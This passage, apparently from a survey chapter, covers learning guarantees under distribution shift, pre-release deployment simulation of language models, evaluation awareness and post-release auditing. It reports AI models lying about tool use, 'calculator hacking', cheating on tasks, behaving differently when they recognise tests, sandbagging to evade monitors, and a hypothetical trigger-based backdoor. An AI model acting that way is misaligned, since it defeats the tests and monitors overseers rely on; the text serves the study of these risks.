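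Klivans and colleagues therefore also use a test based on moments, which are averages of products such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_1^2x_3$. The learner rejects if any deployment moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably from its value in the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree in deployment. To extend this to the true rule, the proof requires two low-degree polynomials that are close on average over the training distribution, with one above the rule and the other below it at every possible input.

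### The price of the guarantee

For 100 measurements, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four. Using the learner also requires knowing a lot about the training distribution and the class of possible rules. The table gives some results from Klivans and colleagues, where $d$ is the number of measurements. An approximate fit does not require any rule in the class to label both datasets perfectly.

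| Class of rules | Training inputs | Fit to both datasets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the centre | Gaussian and similar | Approximate | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Exact | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no answers | Approximate | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform yes-or-no answers | Approximate | $d^{O(\log (s/\epsilon))}$ |
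| Rules that never switch from "yes" to "no" as inputs increase | Uniform yes-or-no answers | Exact | At least $2^{0.04d}$ examples, for large $d$ |

The last row is a lower bound on the number of examples any method needs. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, the bound is about a trillion examples. Learning this class takes far fewer examples when training and deployment data share a distribution.

When the fit is only approximate, the guarantee also depends on λ, the lowest combined error of any single rule on both datasets. For the general moment-matching method, the bound on deployment error is $32\lambda + \epsilon$, which is useless once λ exceeds about 3%.

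A better method could reduce the factor of 32, but not below 1. Suppose the deployment inputs have exactly the training distribution, and their labels either follow the same rule as in training or are all reversed. Completeness requires the learner to accept in the first case. It receives the same data in the second, so it accepts there too and returns the same classifier, which is wrong almost everywhere. In the reversed case λ is 1, because any rule is wrong about each input in either training or deployment, but not both. A guarantee of, say, $\lambda/2 + \epsilon$ would limit the error rate to about 50%, so it would be false. Klivans and colleagues call the reversed case contrived, but no test of the inputs can exclude it.

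Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improved the other part of the bound. The standard guarantee by then was $\lambda + \text{opt} + \epsilon$, where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. Stavropoulos asks instead for a classifier $h$ such that, for every rule $f$ in the class,

$$\varepsilon_T(h,f) \le \varepsilon_S(f) + \epsilon.$$

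Here $S$ is the training distribution and $T$ the deployment distribution, so a developer can check this condition without deployment labels. Applying it to the rule $h^*$ that achieves λ gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h,h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon + \varepsilon_T(h^*) = \lambda + \epsilon.$$

If nothing has changed and the best rule is wrong on 5% of cases, λ is 10%. The standard guarantee then allows an error rate of about 15% and the new one about 10%, but the developer still doesn't know λ.

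### Abstaining on chosen inputs

Rejecting a whole dataset can be wasteful. If 3,000 of the factory's 10,000 readings had fallen in the gap, the model could still have classified the other 7,000 correctly. PQ learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), makes use of this. The name comes from $P$, the training distribution, and $Q$, the deployment distribution. The learner returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on all others. With high probability, it must satisfy

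$$P_{x \sim Q}(\text{answers and is wrong}) \le \epsilon, \qquad P_{x \sim P}(\text{abstains}) \le \epsilon.$$

The second condition concerns training inputs because every deployment input might be unlike anything in the training data, so nobody can limit abstention in deployment in advance. But the abstention rate in deployment exceeds the rate on training inputs by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. If that distance is 0.2 and the learner abstains on 1% of training inputs, it abstains on at most 21% of deployment inputs.

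Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that one rule in the class labels both datasets correctly. It has three steps.

1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the training data.
2. Among the deployment inputs not yet set aside, look for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the deployment data.
3. Abstain wherever the two classifiers disagree, then repeat step 2 until no such classifier remains.

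Each round sets aside more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the deployment data, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so if $h$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the deployment data when the algorithm stopped, the true rule would have been a suitable classifier for another round.

This argument holds even if an attacker picks the deployment inputs after studying $h$. For example, a spammer who finds one explicit image that a filter misses can send thousands of slight variations of it. A filter that examines one image at a time can't catch them, but the cluster they form is easy to detect in the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues imitated this attack with handwritten letters. Half of their 48,000 deployment images were copies of misclassified letters with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network that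 decides when to abstain without using deployment data, got all of the altered copies wrong. A simple version of their own approach, which abstains on images that a second classifier can easily tell apart from the training images, achieved low error while rejecting few ordinary letters.

The general guarantee is weak for small samples. For a threshold rule with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 deployment inputs and 95% confidence, it allows an error rate of about 19%, whereas counting the readings in the gap gave 0.4%. With a million of each, it allows about 2%. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because for some classes of rules, halving the total of error and abstention takes four times as many labelled examples, while halving the error in ordinary learning takes about twice as many. Guarantees are weaker still when even the best rule makes mistakes. If we know only that some rule is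 wrong on at most 1% of each dataset, no learner can guarantee that error and abstention will both stay below about 3.5%.

A model can also abstain mostly on inputs from one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned faces, and would prefer that the developer collect more varied data.

### Tolerance for small changes, and an equivalence

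Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is computationally intractable in the worst case even for very simple classes. The moment test is faster, but it can reject a whole dataset because of a tiny change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) addressed both problems for training inputs with a Gaussian or similarly simple distribution. Its TDS learners accept whenever the total variation distance is at most a small multiple of $\epsilon$. They replace moment matching with a check that no low-degree polynomial has a much larger average square in deployment than in training. If one does, the algorithm discards the inputs where that polynomial's square is largest, nearly all of which are outliers. The same procedure gives a PQ learner that is efficient for a fixed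 $\epsilon$.

A PQ learner makes finer decisions than a TDS learner, and researchers already knew how to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proved the converse for learners that work with every training distribution. If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner can answer everywhere. If it rejects, it has distinguished the deployment data from the training data using some number $m$ of inputs. Replacing $m$ training inputs with deployment inputs one at a time lowers the chance of acceptance overall, so at least one replacement must account for at least $1/m$ of the drop. This gives a weak test for whether a single input came from training or deployment.

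The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only deployment inputs. In regions that contain almost only training inputs, it can give any answer, because deployment inputs rarely land there. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts and provides a classifier.

TDS learning is therefore as hard as PQ learning when the training distribution can be anything. Even for halfspaces, it is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, a type of logical formula for which nobody had an efficient learning algorithm when the paper appeared. So the table's restrictions on the training distribution are probably necessary for efficient learning. But if the learner can query the labels of inputs of its own choosing before it receives the deployment data, halfspaces can be learned efficiently for any training distribution.

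### How far the proofs reach for neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth "sigmoid" units, the running time is polynomial in every quantity if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition that keeps rare inputs from dominating averages. For deeper networks with more general units, the running time is exponential in roughly $k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon$, where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the depth. A network with 1,000 such units and a depth of 10, which is small by the standards of current language models, gives an exponent of about 160 million when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

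These algorithms also train their own predictor, by a form of polynomial regression. They don't certify a network that a developer has already trained.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, developed a bound for ordinary deep networks. Like Rejectron, their method looks for a second classifier, the critic, that agrees with the model on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. If $y^*$ is the true labelling rule, then by definition

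$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \big[\varepsilon_T(h,y^*) - \varepsilon_S(h,y^*)\big].$$

Calculating the term in brackets requires deployment labels, so the method replaces $y^*$ with the critic. Apart from sampling error, the result is an upper bound if the critic makes the term at least as large as $y^*$ does. This condition is plausible because the search chooses the critic to make the model appear inaccurate, while the true labels were not chosen that way. The critics are linear classifiers on the network's internal features.

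Across many image datasets, the bound held almost every time, even where accuracy had fallen by 70%. The "almost" in the title still matters because the bound depends on an assumption that, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out, is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Unlabelled data can give some indication of whether the assumption holds, but can't prove it.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

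Other methods aim for an accurate estimate of the error rate instead of a safe upper bound. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses the model's confidence. If a model is wrong on 10% of a held-out source set and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of that set, the method uses 0.7 as its threshold. If the model's confidence is then below 0.7 on 25% of deployment inputs, the estimated error rate is 25%.

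On several versions of ImageNet with naturally different photographs, the best variant was off by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Its average error rose to between 7 and 18 points on four datasets where the deployment data contained new kinds of object within familiar categories. Other methods that Garg and colleagues tested, including one based on how often two models disagree, were off by 20 points or more.

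Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a hospital's model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the labelled data, half the patients have pneumonia, and shadows appear in 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who don't. The model is therefore wrong for 20% of these patients. Shadows then appear in 84% of new scans, up from 60% in the labelled data.

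If other doctors have begun referring patients because an earlier scan showed a shadow, a shadow may be as likely to indicate pneumonia as it was before. In that case, the model is wrong on 25% of scans with shadows and 12.5% of those without, or 23% overall. If instead there is an epidemic, and pneumonia looks the same on scans as before, 90% of the new patients must have it, and the error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%. The hospital's data are identical in the two cases, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both. In general, the developer can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label for every deployment input. Those probabilities would also be enough to construct the best possible classifier.

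Newer methods use more information but still need such assumptions. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the model's confidence separately for each class, because overconfidence is often worse when some classes are rare. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes evaluators trained on earlier, labeled shifts, which help only if the next shift is similar. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement between models can rise even when their answers are consistently wrong, and adds a broadly trained model as a second reference.

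Most of these estimators are designed for classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model that writes a medical report has no such list, and the probabilities it gives to successive words do not measure the probability that the report is safe to act on.

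## Tests that imitate deployment and models that notice the difference

The developer of a language model can usually draw many realistic test cases from people's conversations with the previous model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation that uses these conversations. It replays a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often such replies contain misbehavior. After the release, OpenAI can compare this forecast with what the model does for real users to see how close a carefully made test comes to being exchangeable with deployment.

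### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the method in five steps.

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that follows each one.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
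4. Count the known kinds with automatic graders, which stay fixed from then on. The rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They involved the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so there were three model changes to predict. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and some other categories, so the forecasts cover only the remaining traffic.

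For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's output. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the real rates. After looking, they corrected two errors in the comparison baselines. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

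### How good the forecasts were

A launch decision depends partly on whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual evidence is "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This method can be compared with the simulation in nine categories across the three changes of model, which gives 27 cases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

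This overstates the difference a little. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so they predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times.

Challenging prompts can still be seriously misleading, because prompts that an old model failed on are a poor sample of the prompts a new model will receive. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of replies that helped with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real traffic. The simulation predicted a fall from 26 to 14 per 100,000.

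The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
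| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the models was off by a factor of 1.5. A simpler method is to assume that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better overall on the preregistered measure (p = 0.66).

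It did better where rates changed a lot, coming closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate moved at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first figure slightly overstates its advantage, because those 11 categories were chosen for having changed that much, so an assumption of no change had to be off by at least 1.5-fold in each. Nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

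Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from differences between categories, since some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for forecasts from the simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change.

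The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. For that many cases, the exact binomial formula gives an upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times higher than that, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the error.

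Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the simulation can reveal misbehaviour nobody had thought of. It was new when GPT-5.1 came out, and the team found that auditing simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But it was already fairly common by then, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method, as used here, to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

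### Errors from the test environment

Two things could have gone wrong with the forecasts. People might have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or GPT-5.4 might have behaved differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running the simulation again on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the rate of misbehaviour when model $A$ continues conversations that people had with model $B$, and $r(A)$ for the real rate. Then

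$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}}_{\text{conversations}}.$$

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation in the simulation and in the product, so a value far from 1 means the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. The second compares new conversations with old ones inside the same simulation, and it never differed from 1 by more than a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. For calculator hacking, the two factors multiply to 21, so the first must be at least 8.

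The team had not expected this. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. They could probably reduce the other factor too. They had sampled conversations from a long period, and misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, so more recent conversations might give better forecasts.

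This error shows that the whole interaction has to be exchangeable, not just the prompts. Choosing prompts at random makes the tested prompts exchangeable with the rest of their pool, but whether the model fails can also depend on the software around it and on what its tools return. A hospital could take a random sample of its scans and still get the wrong error rate if the test computer shrank the images. Importance weights wouldn't help, because the scans are already in the right proportions.

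Tests should also resemble deployment in length. Deployment simulation tests a single reply from the new model, after earlier replies written by the old one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but an agent that works for hours has many more chances to go wrong. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of it and concluded that tests should match real runs in distribution and length. It built new tests from the incidents and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

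### Simulated tools and public conversations

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as editing files or sending requests over a network. A developer can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex.

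To measure realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. With a basic imitation of the tools, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the model imitating the tools could also consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might still see a difference. However, when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in the real runs.

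Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time. This is a rough guide, but it seems surprisingly good for chats about two years old.

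Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which the graders use to recognise dishonesty. Without it, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

The binomial bound also requires that the model has not learned from the test cases. All the private conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and Williams and colleagues don't say whether the candidate models had trained on any of the test conversations. Their error analysis gives some reassurance. GPT-5.4 might have trained on conversations with GPT-5.2, but it can't have trained on its own conversations with users after its release. If such training had made it behave much better on the old conversations, the second factor above would be large, and it was at most about 2.5. A change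 in what people asked for could have hidden part of the effect, though. WildChat has been public since 2024, so any recent model may have trained on it.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently in a test if it recognises it as one. Researchers call the ability or tendency to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

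| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 1–29% |

The simulated traffic was much closer to real traffic than the traditional tests were. Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

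These matching rates are encouraging, but they don't show that a model can't tell simulated traffic from real traffic. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in flagging rates that any detector could produce. This detector produced a difference of about 0.3 percentage points, so the distance is at least about that large, but it could be much larger. The detector was looking for tests in general, and a model that looked for signs of this particular simulation might do better.

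The other two measures count only what the model writes. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, researchers trained probes on the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also worked on real-world prompts, which suggests the model represents this distinction internally, whether or not it mentions it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models and found the distinction becomes clearer as models get larger. Probes can't show whether a model acts on this information.

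A model that acted on the difference between tests and deployment could make a certificate badly wrong. Suppose a model can identify one in a hundred real cases with certainty, and misbehaves only in those. It would pass all of 10,000 tests, and by the rule of three the tester would put its failure rate below 0.03%, when the true rate is 1%. Such a model could be quite bad at recognising tests, because it needs to identify only a few real cases with certainty.

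### A trigger that no test can contain

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes an extreme example of this from Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves badly if it ever sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048 and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a published number with more than 600 digits, and nobody has found its factors.

Developers sometimes look for failures by training an adversary, a second model that searches for inputs on which the first one behaves badly. But if the first model behaves badly only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, even an adversary that understood it perfectly could not produce such an input without factoring the number. The first model could easily recognise the factors, since checking them takes only a multiplication. If someone eventually publishes the factors, the model will encounter them and behave badly.

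Christiano calls this a silly example, but it shows that an input can be easy to recognise yet practically impossible to create in advance. Until someone factors the number, a certificate for this model would be correct, because the model would behave well in deployment. Once the factors are public, deployment contains a kind of case that was missing from the test, and importance weights can't correct for that.

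Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes it. Such estimates might reveal dangers that adversarial training misses, but they would still depend on a distribution of inputs. A distribution that people construct today would give the two primes almost no probability, so even a perfect estimate would be near zero.

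### The safe-to-dangerous shift

The RSA example is contrived, but in 2026 some alignment researchers described a difference between tests and deployment that affects every model. A developer who doesn't yet trust a model has to test it where it can't do much harm. To be useful in deployment, the model needs some power to affect the world, which also gives it some power to do damage. The researchers call this change the safe-to-dangerous shift.

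A developer might test an accounting agent with an imitation bank, then connect it to a real one. The developer can make the imitation more realistic, but the agent must not be able to lose anyone's money in the test. If the agent can work out whether its transfers are real, it can tell whether it is in deployment. This difference between testing and deployment matters less for a chatbot that only writes replies, because a message can look the same to the model whether or not anyone will read its answer.

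Tests are not always as safe as their designers intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes three incidents, among 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests, in which Anthropic's models reached the live systems of outside organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. A model that believed the testers would have wrongly thought that its actions had no real consequences. No developer would deliberately make tests more realistic in this way.

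The safe-to-dangerous shift also makes it hard to measure evaluation awareness before release. Developers want to know before they deploy a model whether it will behave differently in deployment, but they have to deploy it to find out. They could compare its behaviour in a pretend test and a pretend deployment, but both have to be safe, so a capable model might correctly recognise both as tests and behave well in both. Similarly, nobody can confirm that a probe recognises deployment without data from a real deployment. Williams and colleagues could compare GPT-5.2's awareness in real and simulated traffic only because people were already using the model.

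### Limits on what a model can notice

The researchers who described the safe-to-dangerous shift also proposed a partial solution. A team of trusted human experts, with help from AI, would work in two kinds of setting and try to tell them apart. One would closely follow the safety test. The other would give the team real access to coding tools, computing clusters and the internet, making it dangerous in the same way as deployment. The developer can allow this access because it trusts the team.

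The team would also train a classifier on labelled transcripts of its work, to pick up patterns that people miss. If neither the team nor the classifier could tell the two settings apart, this would be some evidence that a model of about human ability couldn't either.

The argument works only if the team is at least as good as the model at telling tests from deployment. Language models can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from. The classifier would use this ability only after people had decided what to investigate, whereas a model might use it to decide where to look. The researchers consider this the main gap in their proposal, and they expect that systems far beyond human ability could tell the difference anyway.

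Tests also cover far fewer situations than deployment does. A model that needs only one opportunity to cause a disaster can wait for whichever of a billion deployment situations looks most convincingly real, and the tests give little information about how it will behave in that one.

Another reply is that current models aren't capable enough to exploit the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

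This reply doesn't assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. But it relies on tests of ability, which a model might deliberately do badly on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. The result shows what Astra can do under pressure, and OpenAI's other tests suggest it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

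Developers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, and added a classifier that checks whether a scenario looks realistic. Both changes reduced measured evaluation awareness in an experiment with ten models. Because Anthropic's judges worked from transcripts, the drop might mean that the models noticed less or only that they gave fewer signs of noticing. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two more options, limiting what models learn about tests during training and suppressing awareness directly.

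### Evidence from recent models

Evaluation awareness has already made some test results unusable. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. The model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic assumed it was also aware of this when it didn't say so. The company explained that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of this kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, gave a similar reason for being unable to assess Claude Opus 4.6 properly.

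Later models seem to notice tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized". According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at high effort.

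The most comparable figures come from Anthropic's automated audits, which examine a model's internal states as well as its words. In these audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic defines such a score as meaning that awareness affected a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

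An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence of the size of the effect. It used Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a task that tempted it to cheat, the model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

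Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and a wrong one had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

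*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related result for Qwen3-32B, an open model. On a set of safety prompts, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse, so a safety margin added to the measured failure rate may suit one model or test but be wrong for another. Hsu and Arnesen are starting to track the gap between test and deployment behavior directly, but this requires data from real use, so the size of the gap for a new model is unknown until after its release.

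Even a realistic test needs a grader that can recognise misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is also less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. In the earlier study, the misalignment graders read the model's reasoning. If the graders in this simulation did too, some of the drop in flags might come from misbehaviour they missed, and making the tasks more realistic would not reveal how much.

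## Auditing and monitoring a released system

Once people are using a model, its developer can check real cases instead of imitating them. Random sampling makes the checked cases exchangeable with the rest, so it provides the test–deployment exchangeability that Shah's slogan assigns to safety, and the developer doesn't have to argue that a test is realistic. However, the developer gets this evidence only after the model has acted.

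### A random audit of a million answers

Suppose a model gave 1,000,000 answers last month. After the month ends, a random number generator picks 1,000 of them, and experts check these and find no failures. If $F$ of the million answers are failures, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

$$\binom{1{,}000{,}000 - F}{1{,}000} \Big/ \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}.$$

This is just above 5% when $F$ is 2,989 and just below when $F$ is 2,990. So with 95% confidence, at most 2,989 of the 999,000 unchecked answers are failures, or about 0.3%. The binomial bound is almost the same, 2,991 in a million, because the sample is a small part of the pool.

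The bound requires no assumptions about the month's questions or the model's training, because the generator supplies all the randomness. Evaluation awareness doesn't invalidate the bound either. Auditors choose which answers to check after the model has given them, so the model can't behave well only on those.

A rate of 0.3% still allows nearly 3,000 failures a month. The experts would have to check about 238,000 answers and find no failures to show that there were at most ten, and more than 950,000 to rule out even one.

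The audit must also select answers unpredictably. If staff know that the auditor takes every thousandth answer, they can give those answers extra care. The record must be complete too, since the auditor can't select an unrecorded answer. If 1% of answers go unrecorded, all of those could be failures, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%. The developer may check risky answers more often than routine ones, as long as they know each answer's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it.

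The experts' labels must be correct. If they miss half of all failures, a clean audit bounds the true rate at about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If wrong answers tend to be convincing (Shah's worry about justifications), the experts may miss far more than half without knowing it.

Finally, the bound covers only the month the generator sampled from. Applying it to next month requires assuming that nothing important will change, and an audit of last month can't support that assumption.

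### Watching the failure rate continuously

A developer could repeat the audit every month and raise an alarm if the failure rate looks too high. But if each audit independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%, and more frequent audits raise it further. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary confidence bound that is wrong 10% of the time at any one sample size. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

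They solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a stated probability. Let $R_t$ be the running failure rate, the average probability of failure over the first $t$ deployment cases. The sequence provides a lower bound $L_t$ after every case, such that

$$P(\text{for some } t,\; R_t < L_t) \le \delta_T.$$

Their monitor then works in four steps.

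1. Before release, the developer uses held-out cases to compute an upper bound $U$ on the original failure rate. This bound has at most a probability $\delta_S$ of being too low.
2. The developer chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest increase that doesn't justify an alarm.
3. After each deployment case with a known label, the developer updates $L_t$.
4. If $L_t > U + \epsilon$, the monitor raises an alarm.

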